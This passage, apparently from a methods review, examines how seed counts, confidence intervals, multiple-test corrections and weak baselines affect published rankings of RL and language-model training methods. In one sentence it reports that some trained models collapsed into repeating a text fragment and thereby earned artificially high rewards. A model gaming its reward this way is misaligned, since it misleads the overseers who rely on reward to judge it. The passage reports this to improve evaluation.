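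Dropping extreme scores was originally meant to deal with differences between tasks. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* endorses the interquartile mean for collections like Atari, where some games are trivial and others are nearly impossible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it because a few unusually high scores can inflate an Atari mean. But *Empirical Design* warns against using it to avoid doing more runs when the failures come from the algorithm. In that paper's experiments, DQN failed occasionally on nearly every small task. On a task with a cliff, some agents learned to jump off it at the start of every attempt. On another task, about 5% of runs failed badly. Ten runs would often include no such failure, and if they included one, the interquartile mean would drop it.

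*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a trimmed average within each task. It trains nine seeds, drops the best two and the worst two, and averages the other five. The result would be the same however much lower the two worst runs scored.

In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) report a case where the choice of measure changed a ranking. Their agent explores by choosing goals that are both new and reachable, and they tested versions that multiply or add the scores for these two qualities. On coverage, or how much of the environment the agent visits, the version that adds them ranked second by interquartile mean but only fifth by median because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. On one of those mazes, its coverage averaged 0.09 (standard deviation 0.25), compared with 0.32 for the version that multiplies them.

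Yang and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the interquartile mean, since it shows typical performance. But collapsing on hard mazes is a serious weakness in an exploration method, and the median also shows it poorly. Medians recalculated from the scores for each environment are 0.825 for the fifth-place version and 0.826 for the fourth. The collapsing version's lower score on the easier of the two mazes moved a different task into the middle. Its much worse collapse on the other maze didn't affect its median, because that was already its lowest score. By the mean, the version that adds came third. The collapse is much easier to see in their table of separate environments than in any of the three summaries.

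### How many runs make an interval trustworthy?

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The percentage in which it actually does is its *coverage*. Agarwal and colleagues measured coverage using 200 runs of DER on each game. They treated the combined result of those runs as the true value and built intervals from smaller samples. For summaries over all 26 games, stratified bootstrap intervals had close to 95% coverage with five to ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. For the average on a single game, coverage was often below 95% even with 30 runs.

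For the mean, part of the shortfall at three runs arises because resampling N runs reproduces, on average, only (N − 1)/N of the true variance. With three runs, the interval is about 18% too narrow, however many tasks there are. This lowers its coverage to about 89%, compared with nearly 94% for ten runs. On a single task, three runs may also agree by luck, but such accidents mostly average out over 26 games. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, because the first runs happened to agree.

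Reporting every task separately avoids the problems of a summary but raises the risk of false positives. If two methods are equally good on all 26 games and a researcher tests each game at the 5% level, there is a 74% chance of at least one false positive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which makes each real difference harder to detect.

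Jordan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about the number of runs. They ran each of their eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of the 14 tasks, over 37 million runs in total, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds. When all tasks and baselines had equal weight, the bootstrap intervals were reliable only with at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task, according to the paper's text. (A figure caption gives 50.)

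They also tried "adversarial" weights, calculated so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights suited it. The resulting intervals were reliable with as few as ten seeds but too wide to separate the algorithms. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless it was clearly ahead on every task.

The two papers disagree less than their figures of 10 and 100 runs suggest. Agarwal and colleagues checked one interval at a time, for one algorithm. Jordan and colleagues required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be right at once, so each had to be right more than 99% of the time. That level of reliability depends on rare outcomes, which a small sample may not contain. They also chose the mean so that failures would count. Ten runs per task may therefore be enough for an interval around one method's interquartile mean over many tasks, but not for a full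 ranking of eight methods that takes their failures into account.

### Is benchmarking still worth doing?

Jordan and colleagues surveyed 144 reinforcement learning papers from a 2022 conference and found that 91% compared methods on benchmarks, while 35% included an experiment on how a method works. They argue that benchmarks alone can't support strong claims about which method is best. Even their small tasks, where a run takes minutes at most, needed a very large number of seeds. One GRPO run in Chaudhry's comparison took 25 GPU-hours, so 100 seeds of a single method would take 2,500 GPU-hours at that rate.

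One response is to present scores as examples of what a method can do, without ranking the methods. Another is to compare fewer methods. In simulations by Jordan and colleagues, the best algorithm was easier to identify when fewer were compared, provided that no close rival remained.

Researchers can also look for larger effects. If a gap takes 1,000 seeds to detect, one three times as large takes only about 110. The 100-seed figure comes from a particular set of algorithms and tasks. Other comparisons may need fewer seeds, but a team with three can't assume that three are enough.

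Jordan and colleagues favour a third option, testing one mechanism at a time. Their example compares two ways of making an agent explore a small grid of four rooms. One gives extra reward for rarely tried actions, and the other starts the agent in rarely visited places. They predicted that the second would make the agent spend more time in the room farthest from the usual start. It did, at both reward bonuses and at every level of random movement they tried. A benchmark score would have shown only which agent earned more reward, and that could have depended on the size of the bonus.

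They used 100 runs for these experiments too, so testing a mechanism doesn't necessarily take fewer seeds. But it gives researchers more questions to choose from. If they can do only one long run, they can save its state, continue it briefly with each version of a component, and compare the short-term effects. Feng and colleagues restarted a saved GRPO run in a similar way.

But a team can't use results from a four-room grid to choose a training method for a language model. Jordan and colleagues accept that benchmarks remain useful for checking whether an idea works outside a controlled experiment. The strongest evidence would combine an experiment showing that a mechanism does what its designers say with a benchmark showing that this matters on realistic tasks.

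### Why the result may not hold on new tasks

A claim about a fixed set of tasks differs from a claim about tasks in general, just as it does for questions. Suppose a new method's gains on five tasks are 12, 9, 3, −1 and −3 points, each with a standard error of 1 point after averaging over enough seeds. The average gain is 4 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 4.9, so the new method is clearly better on average over these five tasks.

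A claim about other tasks must also account for how much the gain varies from task to task. The standard deviation across the five tasks is 6.4 points. If we treat them as a random sample, the standard error of the average gain is 2.9 points and the interval runs from −4 to 12. More seeds would hardly narrow it. Even this wider interval is optimistic, because benchmark designers rarely draw tasks at random from the ones users care about.

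When Agarwal and colleagues (2021) resampled the Atari games as well as the runs, their confidence intervals became much wider. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on different subsets of Atari games. The ranking of the two algorithms changed with the choice of games, even though Castro ran five seeds per game and used the interquartile mean and stratified bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

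Two papers that use the same game may be using different tasks. In some games the player has several lives, and a setting determines whether losing one ends the attempt. Castro notes that this setting is off by default in two popular software libraries and on in two others, and that it can have a large effect on DQN's score.

More tasks make a ranking more stable. *DashArena* (2026), which tests how well language models build interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models on 120 tasks and then repeated the ranking on random subsets. On average, subsets of 25 tasks ordered 2.7 of the 28 pairs of models differently from the full ranking, compared with 0.8 for subsets of 100 tasks. Part of the agreement at 100 tasks is automatic, since those subsets contain most of the 120 tasks. The subsets also come from a single benchmark, so they give little evidence of whether the order would hold for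 a different kind of work.

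## Do published rankings of language-model training methods hold up?

Two large studies have ranked the main methods for training language models from preferences and rewards. In each, a single team ran every method on the same models and data, and had no new method of its own to promote. This removes a common source of unfairness, but the rankings still depend on how many runs and test questions each score is based on.

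### Seventeen methods on 200 prompts

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF. In their experiments, a basic form of REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared many more methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers; IPO, which uses the same kind of data with a different loss function; and best-of-N cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

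The team, nearly all at Google, tested every method with the same grid of 27 configurations: three learning rates, three weights for a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and three values of a parameter specific to the method. They chose the values after consulting the methods' designers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless replies. For each method, they picked the best configuration by its reward and by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. They then compared the resulting model with the starting model on 200 prompts, using judges with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The project took more than 3,500 runs.

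Few studies cover so many methods, and the fixed grid kept the team from giving a favourite method more attempts. They also published the chosen settings. The table shows win rates for eight of the methods.

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Helpfulness, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Helpfulness, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |
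| REINFORCE | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| RSO | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64% | 52% | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |

A win rate of 65% on 200 prompts has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or 3.4 points, so its 95% interval is ±6.6 points. For the gap between two such methods, the interval is about ±9.3 points if their results are independent. Testing both on the same prompts probably narrows it somewhat, but the paper doesn't include the per-prompt results needed for a paired calculation. With the smaller judge, nine methods scored between 58% and 66% on summaries, which is too close for the test to distinguish any two of them. Even GRPO's 75% with the larger judge is only 6 points above the next three methods, and the interval for that gap is nearly ±9 points.

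Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to give 80% power. That is about enough to show that a method with a true win rate of 60% against the untrained model does better than the 50% expected if the two were equal. But for ranking two methods that both have win rates near 65%, 200 prompts give 80% power only if the gap is about 13 points, and detecting a 3-point gap would take about 4,000 prompts.

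Another source of error is the judge, which the team estimates is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was truly better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons, and a measured win rate of 69% would mean that the model was better on 97.5% of prompts. That is hard to believe for three different methods on the same task. More likely, the judge was more accurate on these pairs than on the ones used to check it, or its mistakes favoured some feature that training had encouraged.

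These intervals cover only the choice of prompts. The paper reports neither seeds nor intervals, so we don't know how much a second training run would have changed any score. Seventeen methods, each with 27 configurations in three training set-ups (summaries had two reward functions), make 1,377 combinations. More than 3,500 runs would be enough for two or three per combination, but the paper doesn't report whether any were repeats. If each winner was a single run, chance probably helped it win, and a reader who reused its settings would usually get a worse model.

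Picking runs by reward is also risky when a model can earn reward without answering well. Some models in the study collapsed into repeating one fragment of text, and Spangher and colleagues warn that this sometimes produced artificially high rewards. ROUGE should help catch these cases in summaries, but it is a poor measure of how helpful a reply is.

### Which methods led the Google ranking?

The abstract lists IPO, DPO, REINFORCE, GRPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently top-performing, but IPO and best-of-N cloning did well only on summaries. On the helpfulness task, IPO won 48% and 51% of comparisons, no detectable improvement on the untrained model, and ranked 13th of the 18 methods in the results table with both judges. DPO's win rate on that task was 19 points higher than IPO's with the smaller judge, a gap of about four standard errors. GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline (which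 subtracts a typical reward before each update) won at least 62% of comparisons in all four columns of the table. These three form a plausible leading group, but the data don't show how they rank against each other.

The claim that started the project holds up fairly well. REINFORCE with baseline beat PPO by 7 to 12 points in every column. With the larger judge, its average lead over the two tasks was 10.5 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points from the choice of prompts. But PPO might have done better with more tuning. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's reward fell steadily as they lowered λ, a setting that trades bias against variance in the learning signal, and the Google grid did not include λ.

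The chosen learning rates suggest that the grid was also too narrow for other methods. The paper lists the rates chosen for 16 of them in each of the three set-ups, 48 choices in all. Of these, 33 were 10⁻⁷, the lowest value in the grid, and none was 10⁻⁵, the highest. If all three rates were equally good, we would expect about 16 choices of the lowest. Many methods might therefore do better at untested rates, and some could gain more than others. Another nine choices were 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is not in the stated grid, so the search must have differed from the one described.

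The list is also hard to apply. The recommended β for DPO on summaries is 0, but in DPO's usual formula β multiplies the entire learning signal, so a model trained with that value would learn nothing. The team's version of DPO collects new preferences during training, and its β must mean something different.

### Does any variant beat plain DPO?

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) used more seeds and less compute. It introduces oxRL, a code base that runs 51 training algorithms on the same infrastructure, and reports about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The whole project took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions.

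In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds each. Plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Li concludes that none of the variants was significantly better and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

| Variant | Average | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
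| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | 1.5 | +2.8 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | Below 0.0001 |

ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term, would have passed an ordinary 5% test, because the 95% interval for its lead, about 1.3 to 6.9 points, excludes zero. It failed because Li applied the *Bonferroni correction*, the simple correction for multiple tests described earlier. With 19 comparisons, the correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026, and ORPO would have needed a lead of more than 6 points to pass.

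The correction is valid but strict. It suits a researcher who wants almost no chance of recommending even one useless variant. Someone choosing variants to study further might prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with α/19, the second with 2α/19 and so on, then declares significant every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. With α at 5%, only SimPO's deficit is significant. At 10%, the fourth p-value (0.0204) is just below its threshold (0.0211), so ORPO and DPOP both count as better than DPO. Because the conclusion changes with a reasonable choice of α, it is weak support for saying that variants don't help.

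All 19 tests also share the same five DPO runs. If those runs scored low by chance, every variant would look better than it is, and if they scored high by chance, real gains would be harder to see.

The paper says that five seeds give 80% power to detect differences of at least 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. By the power calculation given earlier, five seeds reach 80% power only for a difference of about two standard deviations, or more than three after the Bonferroni correction. With DPO's standard deviation, that is about 4.5 points before the correction and more than 7 after it. The chance of detecting a true 1-point gain was about 10% even without the correction, so the experiment could easily have missed every improvement of the size papers usually report. Reliably detecting a 1-point gain would take about 80 seeds per variant, or 150 with the correction.

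Another result in the same paper is evidence against the null. Li later retrained five methods with three seeds. IPO scored 52.0%, 52.2% and 52.5%, and DPO scored 48.2%, 49.4% and 49.6%. IPO's mean lead of 3.2 points has a p-value of about 0.01 in Welch's test. This is also one comparison among several, and the paper doesn't make clear whether these runs overlap with the five-seed ones, but IPO was ahead in both sets.

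### What default settings can show

Li used default hyperparameters for every variant, reasoning that practitioners usually do the same. The results therefore apply to untuned variants. Li also argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion, but other evidence suggests it could.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points on Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons of answers. DPO's whole gain over the supervised model was 176 points, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was before DPO. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings did not transfer reliably to a different preference dataset. Li used a learning rate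 of 10⁻⁶ for every method and size in the core comparison, which may have suited some methods and sizes much better than others.

The settings listed for SimPO look especially unfavourable. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer, a_w, with that of the rejected answer, a_l. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. The model reaches the margin when a_w − a_l equals γ/β. With Li's values of γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is a difference of 5, so each token of the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as probable, on average, as each token of the rejected one. This is nearly impossible, so training keeps pushing on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is far too large to be noise, but it may say more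 about these settings than about the method.

### When different seeds produce the same run

After the first experiments, Li discovered that many of the repeated runs were not independent. For example, DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

The fault was in how Li's code used DistributedSampler, the part of PyTorch that shuffles training examples and divides them among processors. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows that the sampler has its own seed, which is 0 unless the programmer sets it. Li's code never passed the training seed to the sampler, so every run used the same order of data. Nothing else varied either, because the runs started from the same pretrained weights and learned from fixed examples. In GRPO, the sampled answers would have varied between runs.

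Li corrected the code and retrained five methods at 1.5 billion parameters. The standard deviations below use the usual n − 1 formula. Li divides by n for these methods, which makes the paper's figures about a fifth smaller.

| Method | Original score, all seeds | New scores (seeds 42, 123, 456) | New average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7% | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4% | 0.7 |
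| IPO | 52.4% | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2% | 0.3 |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2% | 2.2 |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1% | 0.7 |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7% | 2.2 |

The ranking by average score stayed the same, but DPO and SimPO each scored higher originally than in any of their three new runs. The first results used a single data order, which apparently raised SimPO's score by nearly 5 points. KTO, which learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, beat IPO with one of the three seeds, so the ranking of those two is still uncertain.

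The reruns at 3 billion parameters are less convincing. Only DPO has scores from two seeds, 16.45% and 12.43%, and KTO's single score of 15.31% lies between them. The scores listed for seed 42 are identical to the original scores for both DPO (16.45%) and SimPO (6.90%). A new data order would be unlikely to reproduce both scores exactly, so these may be the original runs listed again.

The fault may also affect the comparison of 20 variants. Li reports that for 12 of them the final training loss was identical to the last byte across all five seeds. Identical models should score almost exactly the same when they always give their most probable answer, as they did in these tests, yet every variant has some spread in its accuracy. The losses and accuracies may have come from different sets of runs, but the paper doesn't make this clear. If they came from the same runs, the spread arose in testing,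 and the p-values don't measure variation between training runs.

Researchers can find this kind of fault with a few quick checks:

1. Print the identifiers of the first few training examples under two seeds. They should differ.
2. Compare the training loss after several steps. If two seeds give exactly the same values, the seed isn't reaching anything that matters.
3. Treat a standard deviation of 0.0, or scores that agree to the last digit, as a warning.
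4. Check that the order changes from one pass through the data to the next. In PyTorch's sampler, this happens only if the training code calls a function named set_epoch before each pass.

Runs with consecutive seeds can share shuffle orders, because the sampler shuffles with the sum of the seed and the pass number, counting from zero. In three passes, a run with seed 0 uses orders 0, 1 and 2, and a run with seed 1 uses orders 1, 2 and 3. The two runs share two of their three orders, though in different passes. Widely spaced seeds such as 42, 123 and 456 avoid this overlap.

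### Do rankings reverse with model size and task?

Li's most striking claim is that the ranking reverses between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, with SimPO rising from last to first. GSM8K answers can be scored strictly, which requires the expected format, or flexibly, which allows a number elsewhere in the text. Li ranks the methods by the strict score and reports both scores in an appendix.

| Method | 1.5B, strict (average of three seeds) | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
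|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under the flexible rule, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, and its lead over supervised fine-tuning shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7. Li discusses format as a cause of the reversal, and format seems to explain nearly all of that lead. Part of the reversal remains, because supervised fine-tuning was well ahead of SimPO under either rule at 1.5 billion parameters but not at 7 billion.

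Each method also has effectively one run at 7 billion parameters. The paper marks three of the scores ±0.0 because the seeds had no effect, and gives no spread for the other two. Li did not rerun any of them after the correction. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points under the strict rule, but the choice of the 1,319 questions alone gives the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The order of the top two is therefore unknown even under that rule.

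The two comparisons differed in more than model size. Li trained all the weights of the smaller model but used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, for the larger one. To rule out LoRA as the cause, Li tried both approaches at 3 billion parameters and found little difference. That test mostly measured format, because the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. Two of the test's three LoRA scores, 18.04% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.90% for SimPO, also exactly match the original scores from training all the weights. Two different kinds of training would rarely produce the same number of right answers, so these scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

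The evidence that rankings reverse across tasks is weaker still. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, the five methods that Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of problems, more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The order on MATH is therefore mostly chance, and comparing it with the order on GSM8K can't show a reversal. However, the large differences on GSM8K, the source of the training problems, did not carry over to MATH.

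One online method, a version of GRPO, did clearly better than supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters. It averaged 58.0% over three seeds, a lead of 3.6 points (interval about 2.1 to 5.2), and its worst run beat the best supervised run. GRPO took about six times as long to train, and Li did not run it on the larger models.

### When the baseline is too weak

Careful statistics can't make a comparison valid if the older method wasn't working properly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in research on *mixed-policy* methods, which combine learning from worked solutions with reinforcement learning. Several papers had reported that these methods beat the standard approach, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

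Two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the supervised baselines. To save memory, the software splits each batch of examples into smaller portions and adds up their gradients before updating the model. In DeepSpeed, the optimiser received only the first portion's gradients when it ran on the main processor instead of the graphics card. The other bug gave every portion equal weight, regardless of how many tokens it contained. The DeepSpeed bug lowered only the supervised baselines' results, because the mixed-policy methods ran on different software.

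Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs one at a time and trained three seeds of each version. On six benchmarks, average accuracy was 48.3% with both bugs, 49.1% after fixing the weighting, 53.4% after fixing the optimiser and 54.0% after fixing both. A separate code base without the bugs gave 53.8%, which is good evidence that the corrected figure is right. The standard deviations were all below 1 point. Running more seeds of the faulty baseline would have made its average more precise but would not have corrected the error caused by the bugs.

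With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Limozin and colleagues retrained two mixed-policy methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and they scored 46.3% and 48.8%. These gaps are large enough to overturn the published ranking. The 3.8-point lead over SRFT, the strongest competing method, is less certain because SRFT's 53.2% comes from its own paper. LUFFY's published score was also 3.8 points above its retrained score, so differences of this size can arise between laboratories. If LUFFY's score fell only because the new tests were stricter, SRFT's would fall on them too. On three tests outside mathematics, SRFT's published average was 62.5%, higher than the standard recipe's 59.9%.

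The SRFT paper's supervised baseline was weak for a different reason. It was trained with a tenth of the learning rate used for LUFFY and ReLIFT, and with batches twice as large. Limozin and colleagues scored 48.3% with those settings and 53.8% with the LUFFY and ReLIFT settings. Using the stronger baseline cuts SRFT's apparent gain from 7.6 points to 2.1.

In a 2025 note, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for language models. Most of the papers gave the starting model a score well below its score in official releases or standardised tests such as those in *A Sober Look*. In several cases, even the trained model's score was below what the starting model achieved when tested properly. They suggest several causes, including unsuitable prompts or temperatures, limits on answer length, and scoring programs that missed correct answers. Training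 could then appear to improve reasoning when it had mainly taught the model to present its answers in the form the test required.

One of the seven papers, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported gains on MATH500 of 21.4 points with random rewards, 16.4 with rewards for format alone and 28.8 with correct rewards. It put the model's starting score at about 49%, but *A Sober Look* measured about 64% for the same model. Measured from 64%, the gains would be about 6, 1 and 14 points. The ranking of the three rewards doesn't change, since they share a baseline, but the claim that random rewards work nearly as well as correct ones becomes much weaker.

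This recalculation is also flawed because it compares scores from two test set-ups. A better set-up might also raise the trained models' scores, which would restore part of the gain. Finding out requires testing the original and trained models under the same good settings, but the papers had generally not released the trained models. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish model weights and the individual answers behind their scores. The note shows that the published gains are unreliable, but without that test it cannot show how large the true gains are.

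### Which rankings survive?

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger null result than the one for DPO variants. In *DataFlex-RL*, they tested whether GRPO improves when an algorithm chooses which prompts or answers to learn from. They trained 13 configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model with 12 matched seeds each, 156 runs in all, and tested every model on 12 benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO, which samples the three subject areas equally and uses every answer, raised average accuracy by 7.8 points. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting answers differed significantly from it, even without a correction for multiple tests, and their averages were all within about 1 point of one another.

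Twelve pairs give 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations of the paired differences. If sharing seeds doesn't make those differences less variable, that is about 1.3 between-run standard deviations, whereas five seeds per method can detect only a difference of two. Small gains remain possible, but a gain close to GRPO's own is very unlikely for any of these methods in this setting.

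Liang and colleagues also report that the ranking of nine configurations on a related model changed with the choice of benchmarks. The correlation between the ranking on six mostly mathematical benchmarks and the ranking on all 12 was −0.33. Two unrelated rankings of nine items would have a correlation at least that far from zero about four times in ten, so this is evidence that the rankings don't agree, but not that one reverses the other.

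The table gives a verdict on each of the main rankings, along with the evidence that would do most to settle it.

| Published claim | Does it hold? | Most useful missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with baseline lead in RLHF | Probably, as a group without an order | New seeds and lower learning rates |
| IPO and best-of-N cloning are consistently among the best | No, only on summaries | Retuning on the helpfulness task |
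| REINFORCE with baseline beats PPO | Probably, at the settings tried | A sweep of PPO that includes λ |
| No variant beats plain DPO | Not established | New seeds for ORPO, DPOP and IPO |
| SimPO is far worse than DPO at 1.5B | Yes, at the settings used | A smaller margin relative to β |
| SimPO is the best method at 7B | No | Several working seeds under both scoring rules |
| GRPO beats supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K at 1.5B | Yes | A comparison at equal compute |
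| Mixed-policy methods beat the standard recipe on mathematics | No for LUFFY and ReLIFT, probably not for SRFT | SRFT retrained and tested in the same set-up |
| Choosing data adaptively improves GRPO | No clear gain | Enough seeds to detect gains below 1 point |

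## How should a limited budget be spent and the results reported?

Several of the rankings in that table are unsettled because nobody has trained a few configurations again with new seeds. A team planning a new comparison can avoid the same problem by working in this order:

1. Train the baseline again with about five new seeds, and test each trained model several times.
2. Write down the claim, the smallest difference that would matter, the tuning budget and the rule for stopping.
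3. Tune both methods within that budget.
4. Train each winning configuration again with new seeds.
5. Report every one of those final runs, including failures.

### Start with the baseline

Repeating the baseline measures both training noise and testing noise. Suppose a team trains the baseline five times and tests each model four times, and repeated tests of one model have a standard deviation of 4 points. The average of four tests then has a variance of 16/4 = 4 from testing alone. If the variance of the five averages is 5, training accounts for the remaining 1, so the standard deviation between training runs is about 1 point. This estimate is rough, because five runs like these are compatible with any value from zero to about 6 points.

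Repeated runs also show whether the baseline performs as published. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce a well-known comparison of SAC and DDPG, two algorithms for continuous control, on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. The original paper used five runs. With 30 runs, SAC's average was lower than the published one and its runs varied more. The published code began with 10,000 random actions, which the paper didn't mention, and adding them brought the average close to the published figure. The runs still varied too much, and the results matched best when the researchers reproducing the work kept only the best five of their 30 seeds, though this doesn't show that the original team selected seeds. The reproducing researchers then ran DDPG with settings tuned by others and a different kind of exploration noise. When neither algorithm started with random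 actions, DDPG was at least competitive with SAC.

### Fix the claim before tuning

A testable claim includes the model, the test and the tuning budget. An example is "Starting from this 7-billion-parameter model, with ten configurations per method, the new method beats GRPO by at least 2 points on these 500 questions." The smallest difference that matters and the baseline's standard deviation determine the number of final seeds. If both are 2 points, each method needs 17 seeds for 80% power.

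If that is too many, *Empirical Design* recommends asking a different question. It gives the analogy of an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat and would have to do other research rather than publish a study of one rat. A team might use a smaller model or compare fewer methods. For example, to test a new component, it can add the component to two existing methods and compare each with its original version. This takes two comparisons rather than a ranking of all four versions.

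The tuning budget should also cover ablations, in which researchers remove one component to see whether it matters. They have usually tuned the other settings with that component in place, so the reduced version may do worse only because they didn't retune it.

The stopping rule should fix the number of final seeds, the length of each run and the treatment of runs that fail. Adding seeds until the result becomes significant produces too many false positives. If a team tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result, it will find a difference between identical methods about 14% of the time. A team that tests only halfway and at the end can keep the overall false positive rate near 5% by using a threshold of 2.9% each time. Both figures assume enough runs for the normal approximation to hold.

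### More runs or more tests per run?

Let σ_run be the between-run standard deviation and σ_eval the standard deviation of repeated tests of one model. If a team trains n models and tests each k times, the variance of the average score is (σ²_run + σ²_eval/k)/n. If training costs c_train, one test costs c_eval and the total budget is B, the team can afford n = B/(c_train + k c_eval) models. Substituting this for n gives

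$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{run}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{k}\right)\left(c_{\text{train}}+k\,c_{\text{eval}}\right)$$

Multiplied out, only two terms depend on k. One is k c_eval σ²_run, which grows with k, and the other is c_train σ²_eval/k, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}\;\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}{c_{\text{eval}}\;\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}}$$

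In the baseline example, the standard deviations were 4 points for testing and 1 point for training. If training uses 100 units of the budget and a test uses 1, k is √(100 × 16/1), or 40. The table shows what a budget of 1,400 units achieves, allowing fractions of a run.

| Tests per run | Cost per run | Runs | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 13.9 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 110 | 12.7 | 0.45 |
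| 20 | 120 | 11.7 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 140 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 180 | 7.8 | 0.39 |
| 400 | 500 | 2.8 | 0.61 |

Testing each model once is very wasteful here, but 20 to 80 tests are nearly as good as 40. A rough estimate of the noise is therefore enough to choose k, the number of tests per run. Even if the true between-run standard deviation were 6 points, 40 tests per run would give a standard error only 12% above the lowest possible.

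The best number of tests per model, k, doesn't depend on the budget, so a team with more money should train more models and test each as often as before. When training noise and testing noise are equal, as they roughly were in the label-free training on AIME'24 by Gkountouras and colleagues, k is the square root of the cost ratio. σ_eval should include only noise that changes from one test to the next, which excludes error from the choice of questions.

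### Four ways to spend 60 runs

Suppose a team has 60 runs to compare two methods, each with a between-run standard deviation of 2 points. It could try 27 configurations of each method once and train each winner with 3 new seeds. The difference between the final averages would then have a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or 1.6 points. If it instead tried 10 configurations of each and trained each winner with 20 new seeds, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

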